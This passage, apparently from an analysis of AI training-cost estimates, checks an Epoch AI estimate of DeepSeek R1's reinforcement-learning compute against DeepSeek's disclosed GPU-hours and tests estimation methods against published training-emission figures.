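Both sides assumed $2 per GPU-hour, so the comparison tests the hours and not the price.

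Erdil's cost estimate was only 3 to 5 times too high, even though it assumed nearly 100 times too many answers, because a second mistake offset most of the first. Erdil assumed that reinforcement learning would use the chips about as efficiently as pretraining. With Erdil's figures of eight FLOP per active parameter per token and 4,000 tokens per answer, 5.3 million answers would take 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. DeepSeek used 101,000 H800-hours, which implies a utilization of about 2% of the 16-bit peak. If the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, utilization would be 3.5%. Erdil had dismissed around 5% as unrealistically low. Both utilizations are below the range in the main text of Denain and Wu's analysis but within the one in its appendix, which is a good reason to prefer the appendix's range.

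The $1 million estimate is off by slightly more than the factor of 3 that Epoch AI's Confident class allows. The estimate of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP was probably 50 to 100 times too high, which is outside even the Speculative class. Erdil identified the number of answers per step as the biggest source of uncertainty, but the only alternative number the article considered was half as large.

The error then carried over into other work. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* used the estimate as a possible baseline for OpenAI's o1, while noting its many uncertainties. It is also the source of the claim that R1-Zero's reasoning training took about 20% as much compute as V3's pretraining. But DeepSeek's figures imply that it took well under 1% of the FLOP and about 4% of the chip time. All of R1's added training cost about $0.3 million, whereas the 20% figure would put the reasoning training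 alone at about $1 million, or $2 million if utilization was half that of pretraining.

That 20% also set the top of the range for V4-Pro's post-training, so the range now has weaker support. V4-Pro's share could still be that high, because developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since R1. The estimated GPU-hours are less sensitive to this share, because fewer operations at lower utilization can take just as long. For example, post-training needs 2.7 million GPU-hours whether it uses 10% of pretraining's operations at 10% utilization or 3% at 3%.

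Even the disclosed figure caused confusion. *DeepSeek says R1 model training cost only $294,000* (2025), a news report, pairs the total cost with 512 chips running for 80 hours, which would imply a price of $7.18 per GPU-hour. But the 80 hours cover only the last stage, while the $294,000 also includes R1-Zero's 198 hours on the same number of chips and 5,000 GPU-hours for creating data.

### Larger tests using carbon emissions

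More developers publish their training emissions than their costs, and estimating emissions requires many of the same inputs, including FLOP, chip type and utilization. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found that estimates from sparse information were generally consistent with published figures. One of its largest errors was for BLOOM, with an estimate of 220 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent compared with a published 50 to 80. The estimate relied on wrong assumptions about where the model was trained and the local electricity supply. A cost estimate can be wrong for a similar reason if the estimator picks the wrong chip or number format, and an error range for utilization won't account for that mistake.

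Wang and colleagues tested their method on 292 models with published emissions. They estimated 8,176 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, close to the published 8,930. For Llama 3 70B they estimated 1,010 tonnes, but the published figure was 1,900. 74% of the estimates were within a factor of 2 of the published figure and 82% were within a factor of 3.

These rates slightly overstate the accuracy of the estimates, because Wang and colleagues first excluded unreliable disclosures and then dropped the 5% of models with the largest errors and the 5% with the smallest. If all the large errors they dropped exceeded a factor of 3, the rates before trimming were about 72% and 79%. A factor of 3 would have been too narrow as a 90% interval for these models.
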